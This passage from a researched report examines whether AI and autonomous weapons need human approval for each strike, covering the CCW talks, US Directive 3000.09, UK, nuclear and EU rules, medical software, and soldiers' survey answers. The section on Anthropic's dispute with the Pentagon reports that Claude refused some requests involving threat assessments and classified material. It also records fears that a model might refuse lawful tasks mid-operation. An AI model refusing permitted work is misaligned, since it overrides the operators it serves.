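Governments have debated this mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose parties restrict particular weapons through protocols. In 2023 they told a group of governmental experts to formulate "elements of an instrument", without deciding what kind of instrument it would be. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block agreement. Liu (2025), in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, thought the group might well fail to agree. Before the last sessions, Le Poidevin (2026), in *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*, described the group's aim as a non-binding text that could pave the way for negotiations.

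The group nevertheless adopted its report on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. According to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), 128 countries supported it.

Paragraph 25 contains the definition, which the diplomats call a characterisation. An earlier draft, the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), defined a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other components that could identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening. A weapon still counted if a person had set the parameters of its targets, or if an army could use it without killing anyone, for instance to destroy equipment.

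Before the group adopted the report, its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said, according to a United Nations transcript, that he understood the definition in paragraph 25 to depend on what a system is capable of doing. The group had declined to base the definition on the designer's purpose or the system's main function. On that reading, a C-RAM gun with an automatic mode is presumably an autonomous weapon even while its crew presses the button for every burst.

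The chair also explained that a "specific group of targets" is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have picked themselves, such as a particular formation, not a class of objects within which the machine chooses. As under the US directive, a weapon sent against a chosen formation of tanks therefore seems to fall outside the definition, while one sent to find any tank of a given type falls inside it.

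### What the text prohibits

The July 2026 draft put its prohibitions in paragraphs 31 to 34. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of international humanitarian law, singled out paragraph 32. That paragraph forbids using an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack cannot be anticipated and limited as that law requires. A munition that roams a district for a week, attacking any vehicle that fits a profile, would probably fail this test, while a gun that can reach only the airspace over its own base could pass.

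The ICRC linked paragraph 32 to the call in paragraph 39(c) for predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. It argued that the two paragraphs together put the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks into practice. The prohibitions are therefore useful but add little to what the law already forbade.

The chair shortened the list in the last week by cutting the old paragraph 34, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript of the session on 3 September. Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounds like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already have. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the loss, and Austria mentioned that the paragraph had dealt with manufacturing, among other things. Because of the cut, the July draft's paragraph 36 became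 paragraph 35 in the revised version.

### From "meaningful" to "control and human judgement"

Paragraph 36 of the July draft required human judgement and control, and its subparagraphs (a) to (d) set out measures for exercising them. The ICRC valued these measures as practical guidance for operations and insisted that the group keep their level of detail.

"Meaningful" had disappeared from the wording well before then. Article 36, the group that had launched "meaningful human control", treated "context-appropriate human involvement and judgement" as another way of saying it in *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024). The next version was "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, a newsletter that follows the talks, a later redraft moved this phrase from the part that restated existing law to the part on duties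 specific to autonomous weapons. The move implied that human judgement and control might be something new that states would have to provide.

By September 2026 the chair and the American delegate were speaking of "control and human judgement". On a literal reading, "human" now describes only the judgement, so a programmed limit might count as control. But French and Italian delegates described the same text as requiring *human* control, and the transcripts were generated automatically, so the word order is weak evidence of a retreat. Still, others had noticed a drift, and UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a side event that week with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

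The new wording, "context-appropriate", allows for the different kinds of supervision that a ship's gun and a drone over a town need, but it sets no standard for the quality of that supervision. Someone who objects to the soldier with the red light can no longer appeal to the word "meaningful" and must instead persuade whoever judges the context.

### No approval required for each attack

The text does not require a person to approve every attack. This follows almost inevitably from its definition of an autonomous weapon as one that can engage without a person intervening. Requiring a person to approve each engagement would forbid the autonomous use of every weapon the text covers. The experts chose instead to prohibit some systems and regulate the rest.

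According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair asked delegations during the drafting whether the law always requires human control during selection and engagement, or whether people can sometimes exercise it indirectly, before the weapon selects anything. The final text allows indirect control, since Italy describes it as saying that people exercise judgement and control "directly or indirectly".

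Türkiye put a still looser reading on record before it joined the consensus. In its view, the text does not require constant direct control at every phase, and 36(d) allows autonomous functions, including for self-protection and navigation, within mission parameters that a person has already authorised. Türkiye made its agreement depend on this reading, though no other delegation has to accept it.

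France welcomed the report and listed several subjects that the group still had to work out, including limits on a system's power to change its own mission parameters. The evacuation vehicle's detour raised the same issue, and the agreed text does not settle it.

The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records In den Bosch's summary of the rest of the report at a preparatory meeting a few days later. The report affirms that international humanitarian law applies, and covers responsibility and accountability. It also calls for measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, on the principle that people must be able to understand the weapon's use and expected effects. The chair maintained that the report specifies how people are to exercise control and judgement, but Panama complained that some of the practical guidance on this had been removed.

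### What each side wanted, and why

The ICRC wanted two additions to the July draft. It proposed a ban on autonomous weapons that a person's presence can trigger, or whose target profile represents people. It found it hard to imagine a realistic combat situation in which such a weapon would not seriously endanger civilians, the wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also feared that police forces would adopt the weapons and that armed groups and criminals would obtain them.

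Its other proposal would limit autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships. A tank remains a military objective, whereas a bus that carries troops in the morning is one only while it does so, and may be full of civilians by the time the weapon strikes. Earlier drafts had contained this restriction, but the group had dropped it. The chair mentioned neither proposal in his summary of the final report.

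These two limits would provide some of the protection that people expect from human approval. A person approving a strike is supposed to notice if someone surrenders or if the soldiers have left the bus. The ICRC would not allow the machine to attack targets where someone needs to watch for such changes.

In the last week of talks, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to adopt the draft as it stood or in a stronger form, and to keep paragraph 36. It warned that anything weaker would undo 12 years of discussion. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, still used the old phrase "meaningful human control", arguing that nobody can be meaningfully accountable without it.

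Russia opposed new rules because it considers existing law sufficient, and it argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. It accepts that human control helps to ensure compliance with the law, but wants each state to decide what form that control takes. In practice, this would let a government describe almost any arrangement as human control.

The United States praised the definition and the paragraphs on control and human judgement. Its main concern was that the text must not present a rule as binding on every state when it binds only some, since states belong to different treaties. Its own directive refers to "appropriate levels of human judgment" rather than control, which may be why it liked the September wording. For the next stage it wanted several years, more meeting days, specialist subgroups and discussion of what armed forces already do. It did not commit to a binding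 treaty.

China, which said the least, welcomed the report, supported developing rules within the Convention and asked for a mandate that everyone could accept. Hepworth and colleagues recall that China backed a ban in 2018, but they call its criteria technologically and logically implausible. If nobody could build a weapon that met those criteria, the ban would not restrict the states that supported it.

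The states that want a treaty accepted the September text as a minimum. Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute, and argued that more open-ended discussion would settle nothing. It also worried that governments would interpret the law differently. Switzerland wanted a legally binding instrument but was open to combining it with political commitments. Panama proposed that the group meet for five days at most if it was only going to repeat itself.

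This camp was growing. In September 2025, 42 states declared themselves ready to negotiate, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Cross-regional group of states ready to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons*. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70, including 66 parties to the Convention. Those 66 were just over half of the parties, but they could not compel the others because the body works by consensus.

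### The Review Conference of November 2026

In October 2026 the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, and 163 states supported the resolution. Opponents could not block it because the committee can decide by majority vote, but they could block a decision at the Convention's Seventh Review Conference. The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and ended in the early hours of 21 November.

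The conference agreed on a compromise. A News reports that a group of governmental experts has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol. States that want a treaty got work on an instrument without the states that don't want one having to promise to be bound by it.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. She acknowledged that the Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted one concluded by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and renewed its call for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people.

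If the experts stall again, the 163 states could negotiate elsewhere. Governments did this for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, producing strong treaties that the United States, Russia and China have never joined. South Africa, South Korea and India warned in September against splitting the work between forums. States can choose a text weak enough for the main military powers to accept or a strong one that would not bind them. Until they choose, an operator who wants human approval before every strike will have to rely on national rules to require it.

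## Human approval in national policy, medicine and supplier contracts

The best-known national rule, the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, doesn't require approval of every strike either. Ashton Carter issued the first version in November 2012 as deputy defence secretary, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), and the department reissued it in January 2023. Its central requirement is that the department design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

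### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The US government explained the phrase in a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks. It argued that no single level of judgement suits every weapon, and that people can exercise judgement without manual control by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon. By that reasoning, an officer who switches on a ship's gun because missiles may be coming has exercised judgement before there is a target to approve.

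The rule also requires builders to design such weapons so that people can exercise judgement, but how often they do depends on doctrine and the rules of engagement. A separate paragraph requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates these weapons to use "appropriate care" and obey the law of war.

Human Rights Watch and the Arms Control Association complained that the 2023 edition left the phrase undefined. Like "context-appropriate" in the UN text, the phrase sets no minimum, so it is hard to say which weapons would fail to meet the standard.

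Other parts of the Department of Defense directive are firmer. They require controls that show trained operators which actions they must perform and which the system will perform, with clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A weapon must also complete its engagement within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator, which is close to requiring approval to go beyond those limits. The evacuation vehicle's unapproved detour would have broken this rule if the vehicle had been a weapon.

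These rules bind only one department. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic noted that the directive does not cover law enforcement, border control or the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad. The directive also exempts cyber weapons, so it does not apply to the software that Nayak and colleagues scored.

### Which weapons need senior review

For most autonomous weapons, the directive requires senior officials to approve the weapon itself twice, once before formal development and again before it goes into service. The under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all give the first approval. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research. If the algorithms, the targets or the place of use change substantially, the weapon must go through both stages again.

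The exemptions depend on what the weapon shoots at and why, as these examples show.

| Weapon | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A missile that can attack only the ship an officer has picked | No | It is semi-autonomous and has no autonomous mode |
| A supervised gun that shoots down shells over a staffed base | No | It defends people locally against sudden or massed attacks, and its targets are objects |
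| A supervised gun that protects an uncrewed boat from drones | No | It defends a deployed vessel, and its targets are objects |
| A jammer that picks out enemy radars by itself | No | It uses non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |
| A supervised sentry gun that fires at people | Yes | The exemptions for supervised weapons cover only equipment |
| A munition that searches a valley for any tank of one type | Yes | It selects its own targets and is not a local defence |

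A C-RAM crew could therefore have an automatic mode without any under secretary reviewing it. The exemption covers supervised weapons but does not require the supervisor to approve each shot. The policy seems to draw the same distinction as a soldier who would let a gun shoot at shells by itself but not at people.

The directive does not ban the weapons that need review. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 rewrite lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group to help officials through the process, but imposed no major new limits. The department can also waive the review for urgent military need. U.S. Congress' *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, a section written to amend the US Code, requires notification of such waivers.

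### The update due in September 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. No public replacement seems to have appeared by early December, so the January 2023 text is apparently still in force.

The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), gives little guidance on what the new text should say about human approval. It criticises competitors for using military AI with little regard for "appropriate human oversight", but does not tell the department to keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". It calls for systems that respect the chain of command and are "controllable", which it defines as allowing people to monitor a system and take corrective action. A human on the loop would satisfy that definition.

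The Pentagon had already revised its targeting doctrine in April, without announcing it. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, says the doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", in which a person initiates actions. The doctrine envisages a change to systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them, and says the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems". It also warns against relying on AI without human oversight and leaves commanders responsible for what happens in their area.

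A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This is a stronger statement than any in the directive. But it is a press statement describing practice, and the official did not say which decisions count as critical.

Analysts disagree about what the update should cover. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should now count as a weapon system, along with the drone. Tan thinks the existing definitions need an update but not an overhaul.

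Suppose a program finds twelve trucks and proposes a munition for each, and an officer accepts the whole list with one click. The munitions may well be semi-autonomous under the 2023 directive, because an operator selected the trucks. The directive does not cover the program itself unless it counts as a weapon. If it did, the department would have to ask whether accepting a machine's list amounts to selecting the targets, which matters more for human approval than how the munitions are classified.

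The directive's 2023 text requires realistic testing and applies the department's AI principles to any weapon that uses AI. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* is therefore too sweeping about weapons when it reports that the directive doesn't cover the use of AI or specific testing protocols for it. The claim is more accurate for targeting software that recommends a strike but doesn't fire the weapon itself.

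### The United Kingdom

Britain's Ministry of Defence required "context-appropriate human involvement" in any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets in its 2022 policy on military AI, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. This can mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting its operating limits beforehand.

On paper the British policy is a little stricter than the American directive, because it requires people to be involved, whereas the directive requires only a design that allows for their judgement. In practice the difference may be small, because nearly every weapon has operating limits that somebody set, and the British policy does not specify how tight they must be.

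The ministry also said it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them. Outsiders have trouble checking this. A House of Lords committee asked the government in 2023 to adopt a definition of autonomous weapons, and the government declined.

### Nuclear weapons

For nuclear weapons, the same governments do insist on a human in the loop. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the US promised to keep a person in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using them. The word "informing" matters because a president who approves a launch based on a false computer warning has not exercised much control. Britain likewise promised in a 2022 policy to keep its nuclear weapons under human political control, whatever AI it used in the systems around them.

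Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time the two countries' leaders had said this together. The statement was political, had no means of verification, and didn't specify which steps before the decision a machine may carry out.

The American rule has since become less clear. A framework accompanying an October 2024 national security memorandum prohibited using AI to remove the human from these nuclear decisions. The June 2026 memorandum rescinded the earlier one "and associated guidance", which presumably includes that framework, and its public text does not mention nuclear weapons. Congress had separately declared it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decision. That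 declaration still stands, but it is a statement of policy rather than a ban with penalties.

Governments can be this strict partly because waiting is usually the safer mistake. A shell may land on the base if nobody approves a C-RAM burst in time, but a country that holds back a nuclear launch can still respond later if its submarines would survive an attack. The main pressure to relax the requirement is fear of losing the leaders or their communications before they can give an order.

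### Project Agincourt

On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, a Pentagon command for large numbers of cheap drones and robots. The Straits Times reported in *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* that it is to have a four-star commander and supply autonomous systems to all the services. Owen West, who had been running the department's innovation unit, leads Project Agincourt, the team setting up the command.

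According to the National Law Review, Hegseth's memorandum put West's office in charge of recommending investments and developing a way of buying weapons that emphasises rapid testing and fielding. The next day, the Army issued guidance that included fielding "autonomous fires" and combat vehicles by the 2028 financial year. On 19 October, West and his deputy Max Strasiser wrote that the Pentagon would use exercises, competitions and combat to decide which systems to buy in quantity, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Their memorandum of 30 November called for a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027 and a first operating capability by 1 October, according to Vincent (2026), *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The memorandum described the command's mission as building "scalable, cost-effective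 unmanned capabilities" and winning "the cost exchange".

None of the published accounts of these documents mentions human approval, but that doesn't mean the project has abandoned it. The documents are mostly about organisation and money, and Directive 3000.09 still applies to whatever the command buys. In many cases "autonomous" may refer only to navigation, since a drone that flies itself can still wait for a person's approval before it attacks.

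If units and manufacturers change a drone's software every few weeks in response to combat, some changes may be large enough to require another senior review under the directive. That review was designed for slower programmes, so officials will have to speed it up, find an exemption or grant waivers.

### Anthropic's refusal and the Pentagon's answer

The most prominent demand for human involvement in 2026 came from a supplier rather than an operator. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, would not let the Pentagon use them in fully autonomous weapons.

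The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises the account Anthropic gave in a court petition. The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy for government customers. In July, Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, according to UA.News' *Anthropic seeks rehearing in Pentagon supply chain risk case*. By Anthropic's account, the Pentagon insisted in September that the model be available for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Talks about putting Claude on the Pentagon's general AI platform ended without agreement.

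The dispute became public in February 2026, when Trump and Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security. On 4 March the department sent two notices, each under a different law, designating the company a supply chain risk. Defence contractors could no longer use Claude in their work for the department.

Anthropic based its restriction on weapons mostly on doubts about reliability, whereas Asaro objects in principle. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in February that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that current models were not reliable enough to direct them. He had offered to work with the department on improving them.

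Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell wrote that month that the department had no interest in using AI for autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The department objected to a contractor deciding which lawful uses to allow. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a commentary sympathetic to the government, mentions evidence in the court record that Claude had refused some requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material about violence. Commanders feared that it might also refuse during an operation.

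Soldiers could reasonably share this fear, whatever they think of autonomous weapons. If a model refuses a lawful task in the middle of a mission, it overrides the operator's decision, and the operator may have no time to find another model. Anthropic feared that a weapon would fire without a human decision, while the Pentagon feared that software would fail to carry out a decision a person had made.

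### What the courts have decided

Two courts have reached different results under the two laws. In August 2026, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which defines a supply chain risk largely as the risk of sabotage by an adversary. She found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her as writing that the government wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising it.

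The other law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is broader. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the designation under that law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude not to perform tasks the department considered authorised and necessary, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority saw no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why". Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She did not think Congress had meant to treat a contractor's open and honest restrictions as a supply chain risk.

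The department can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring contractors from using it in defence work, while other federal agencies can still buy it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably grant the rehearing because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

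Both rulings concern what the government may do to a supplier that insists on conditions, and neither depends on whether a weapon needs human approval or whether Claude could direct one safely.

### The other laboratories' terms

OpenAI signed an agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February and published some of the wording. The department may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This restriction resembles Anthropic's condition but depends on the department's own rules, and Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each attack. OpenAI argued that its agreement offers more protection than this suggests, because it refers to the policies in force when it was signed and keeps the models in the cloud rather than on board weapons.

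Axios reported in February that Elon Musk's xAI had accepted "all lawful uses" on classified systems. The Information reported in April that Google had agreed to let its AI be used for any lawful government purpose. Google's contract reportedly stated that the AI should not be used for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gave the company no power to veto the government's decisions.

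The June memorandum then extended the Pentagon's position to other agencies. It orders agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that US forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads it as an order to end contracts with companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The text is somewhat narrower, because it applies to companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" against the policy, and agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year. The prohibition also covers a model that its maker has trained to refuse certain tasks more easily than it covers a contractual promise, which may not be the same as a power to block a system.

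A supplier's contract is unlikely to guarantee an operator a say over each strike. Anthropic lost its defence business over the strictest condition, and its competitors' terms leave the decision largely to the department.

### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires suppliers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include software that ranks emergency calls or decides which patients in an emergency need treatment first. The requirement applies only to civilian systems.

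The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do and interpret its output. The overseer must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, decide not to use the system, and stop it with a button or something similar. The article names automation bias and requires makers to enable overseers to stay aware of it. Under Article 26, the hospital or agency using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

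These are mostly powers to stop and override a system. A dispatch program that sends an ambulance by itself could comply if a trained dispatcher could see what it was doing and redirect the vehicle. Article 14 requires human approval in one case, when a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, although governments can waive this for police and border work if they consider it disproportionate.

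None of these duties applies yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as emergency dispatch. They start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, a group that included medical devices in the original Act.

The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A European army could therefore use a targeting program without human oversight and not breach Article 14, though its recruitment software might have to comply.

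### Medical decisions, with and without a clinician

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers' software from denying, delaying or changing care on the grounds that it is medically unnecessary. Only a licensed doctor, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, can make that decision, and they must consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The software can still approve care without human review.

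ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had signed off more than 300,000 denials in two months with the help of an algorithm, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account and said the process was meant to speed up payment for routine tests. On ProPublica's figures, a doctor approved every denial but had no time to read the patient's file. California's requirement to consider the individual patient would make such a review unlawful, but a regulator would have to examine how the doctors worked to detect it.

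Utah, by contrast, allows software to renew some repeat prescriptions without a doctor's approval. Under an agreement that the state announced in January 2026, Doctronic's software can renew about 190 common medicines for people with long-term conditions. It asks the patient questions, checks the prescription history, and either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the patient to a doctor. The agreement excludes some drugs, including injections, medicines for attention deficit disorder, and painkillers with a risk of abuse. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, and after that the software can renew without their approval.

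The software only continues a treatment that a doctor originally prescribed, which makes the scheme easier to defend. But a drug that was safe last year may be dangerous if the patient's condition has changed, for example through kidney damage. Utah requires human approval only until the software has a track record, while California requires it permanently but only for refusals. Both states allow software to approve requests by itself, which suits insurance better than prescribing, where an approval can endanger the patient.

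## What soldiers, officers and clinicians say they would accept

Neither the rules nor the suppliers' contracts guarantee operators a say over each strike, so the demand for one has to come largely from operators themselves. Researchers have been asking soldiers and officers about this since 2014. The answers vary more than they would if operators generally rejected systems that act without human approval, and many are conditional.

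### From "never" to full acceptance

*Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports answers collected from more than 130 soldiers, mostly American, between December 2023 and September 2024. Some soldiers filled in the forms after mock battles and others online. The researchers work at the US Army's Armaments Center in New Jersey, which develops weapons for the soldiers they questioned.

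The team used four questionnaires, and some soldiers presumably completed more than one. In the first, 88 people answered 15 open questions about fully autonomous lethal weapons. In the second, 140 people rated ten statements about battlefield robots in general, armed or not. Only 22 people answered the third, which was about how confident an AI would have to be before they acted on its output. It covered a person, a four-legged robot and a vehicle as targets, at different phases of an attack. Ten people tried a pilot version of the fourth, which compared two rules of engagement. Under "weapons tight", a unit may fire only at targets it has identified as hostile, while under "weapons free" it may fire at anything it has not identified as friendly.

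Some soldiers wrote that they would never use a lethal autonomous weapon. Others would accept one only if a person oversaw it, gave permission or pulled the trigger. A third group was content to let the AI identify, target and engage by itself. The second group covers two positions. Soldiers who want oversight may be satisfied with a human on the loop, while those who want to pull the trigger want a human in the loop. Mezzacappa and colleagues do not report how many soldiers gave each answer.

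The soldiers were generally more comfortable with AI that finds and identifies targets than with AI that kills. On the whole, they wanted the Army to keep developing autonomous weapons, which they expected to increase their firepower, help them survive and reduce their workload. They didn't regard the machines as teammates or substitutes for other soldiers.

They also wanted commanders and operators to be able to control the weapon throughout an attack, and above all to have an emergency stop in case it endangered civilians or their own side. But an emergency stop is a veto, so this demand is more consistent with having a human on the loop than with refusing to use any weapon that fires without human approval.

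In the open answers, soldiers wanted the weapon to tell friend from foe at least 90% of the time, and some wanted 100% accuracy in recognising civilians and friendly forces, with no risk of friendly fire. But when the researchers asked about particular targets and phases, soldiers were prepared to act once the AI reported a confidence of 70% to 80% on average, and none of the thresholds seems to have been below 60%. An AI with accurate confidence figures is wrong one time in four when it reports 75%. These answers may be compatible, because in the second case the soldier takes the action, which at an early phase may be only a closer look. With 22 respondents it is hard to be sure, and the researchers advise caution about the thresholds.

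They also acknowledge that the questions did not distinguish clearly enough between semi-autonomous and fully autonomous weapons, a flaw that matters more here. A soldier who wrote "never" may have been imagining a machine that picks its own targets, or a missile that homes in on a target a person has chosen.

### Where cadets start to refuse

*Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Galliott and Wyatt, 2020) reports an early 2019 survey of more than 800 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy, nearly all aged 18 to 24. The cadets said how willing they would be to deploy in a team that used robots on a combat mission. The question described four robots, each with more independence than the last.

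| What the robot can do | Cadets unwilling or somewhat unwilling |
|---|---|
| Nothing without a human operator controlling it | 3.3% |
| Some pre-programmed functions by itself | 6% |
| Pre-programmed decisions to use force in set areas | About 32% |
| Decisions to use force independently | About 47% |

The last two figures are calculated from Galliott and Wyatt's percentages. They write that a majority, and in their conclusion a "significant majority", were unwilling to deploy with the fully autonomous robot. But in their own figures, 41.9% of the navy's trainees, 48.2% of the army's and 50% of the air force's were unwilling or somewhat unwilling, which is not a majority in any service. The claim holds only if the trainees who were unsure are counted as unwilling.

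The large jump comes between the second robot and the third, which is the first to make decisions about force. This is good evidence that cadets object to that step rather than to automation in general. Even so, 51.7% were at least somewhat willing to serve beside the third robot. The share willing without reservation hardly changed between the third robot (15.8%) and the fourth (13.2%).

In the first row, twenty-seven cadets didn't want to deploy with a robot even when a person controlled everything it did, so a lack of human approval can't explain their reluctance. The question asked about deploying *alongside* the robot, so a cadet could refuse out of fear of being shot by it, and might feel differently about commanding the same machine from a safe distance.

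### How much autonomy matters beside everything else

Asking people only about autonomy can lead them to exaggerate its importance. To avoid this, Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, used a *conjoint experiment*, in which people respond to descriptions that vary in many ways at once and the researcher then works out which differences affected their answers.

In October 2023, officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges read about a large war in which the Army adopts a new AI-enabled technology against an equally matched enemy. The descriptions had nine attributes:

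- the platform (ground, air or space)
- the purpose, such as strikes or collecting intelligence
- precision
- the degree of autonomy
- the number of civilian casualties
- the number of American soldiers saved
- the contribution to the mission
- the regulation it was under
- which other country had adopted it

A computer chose each attribute at random, and every officer rated nine of the resulting descriptions from 1 ("strong distrust") to 5 ("strong trust"). Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Because the attributes varied independently, he could average the ratings of all the fully autonomous systems, whatever their other attributes, and compare the result with the average for systems that shared control with a person.

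The journal article does not give the exact sample size. In an earlier summary for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, Lushenko reported nearly 100 usable responses and more than 800 ratings. He called the respondents a convenience sample that does not represent the US military as a whole.

Systems with shared control averaged 0.68 for trust and fully autonomous ones 0.59. The gap for precision was slightly larger, with 0.70 for maximum precision and 0.59 for moderate. These are the estimated effects of changing one attribute at a time:

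| Change | Effect on trust (scale of 0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Civilian casualties from the lowest level to the highest | −0.31 |
| Precision from moderate to maximum | +0.11 |
| From shared control to full autonomy | −0.09 |
| From no regulation to international regulation | +0.09 |
| From strikes to collecting intelligence | +0.07 |
| Contribution to the mission from medium to high | +0.05 |

The platform and the other countries using the technology made no clear difference.

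Full autonomy therefore reduced trust, but less than a third as much as heavy civilian casualties did. The reduction was larger for strikes, at about 0.12. If the effects add together, the average officer would trust an autonomous strike weapon with maximum precision nearly as much as a moderately precise one with shared control.

The average for full autonomy is also above the midpoint of the scale, at 0.59, or about 3.4 out of 5. Of the averages Lushenko reports in his main text, only the one for the highest level of civilian casualties, 0.47, falls below the midpoint. Because these are averages, a few officers could still have given autonomous weapons the lowest mark every time. One officer wrote that AI "should not have the final GO/NOGO decision". Another did not rule out a strike system with no human to hold accountable, but set the demanding condition that it be more than 95% accurate.

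The officers trusted systems with shared control more than manually operated ones, and manually operated ones more than fully autonomous ones.

The officers in the experiment knew how many civilians the technology killed and how many soldiers it saved before they rated it, which probably made human control matter less to their ratings. Real operators decide without knowing the outcome, and human approval is partly meant to protect against unforeseen outcomes. Lushenko presents the study as evidence about strategic decisions made in a "war room", but the scenario describes technology used in a war and does not mention advice to a president. He argues that the attitudes carry over between levels of command.

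In November 2023 he extended the survey to nearly 500 cadets training to become officers at American universities. They trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, especially when these contributed most to the mission. The war college results are therefore weaker evidence of what the military as a whole thinks.

### Finnish officers and the last word

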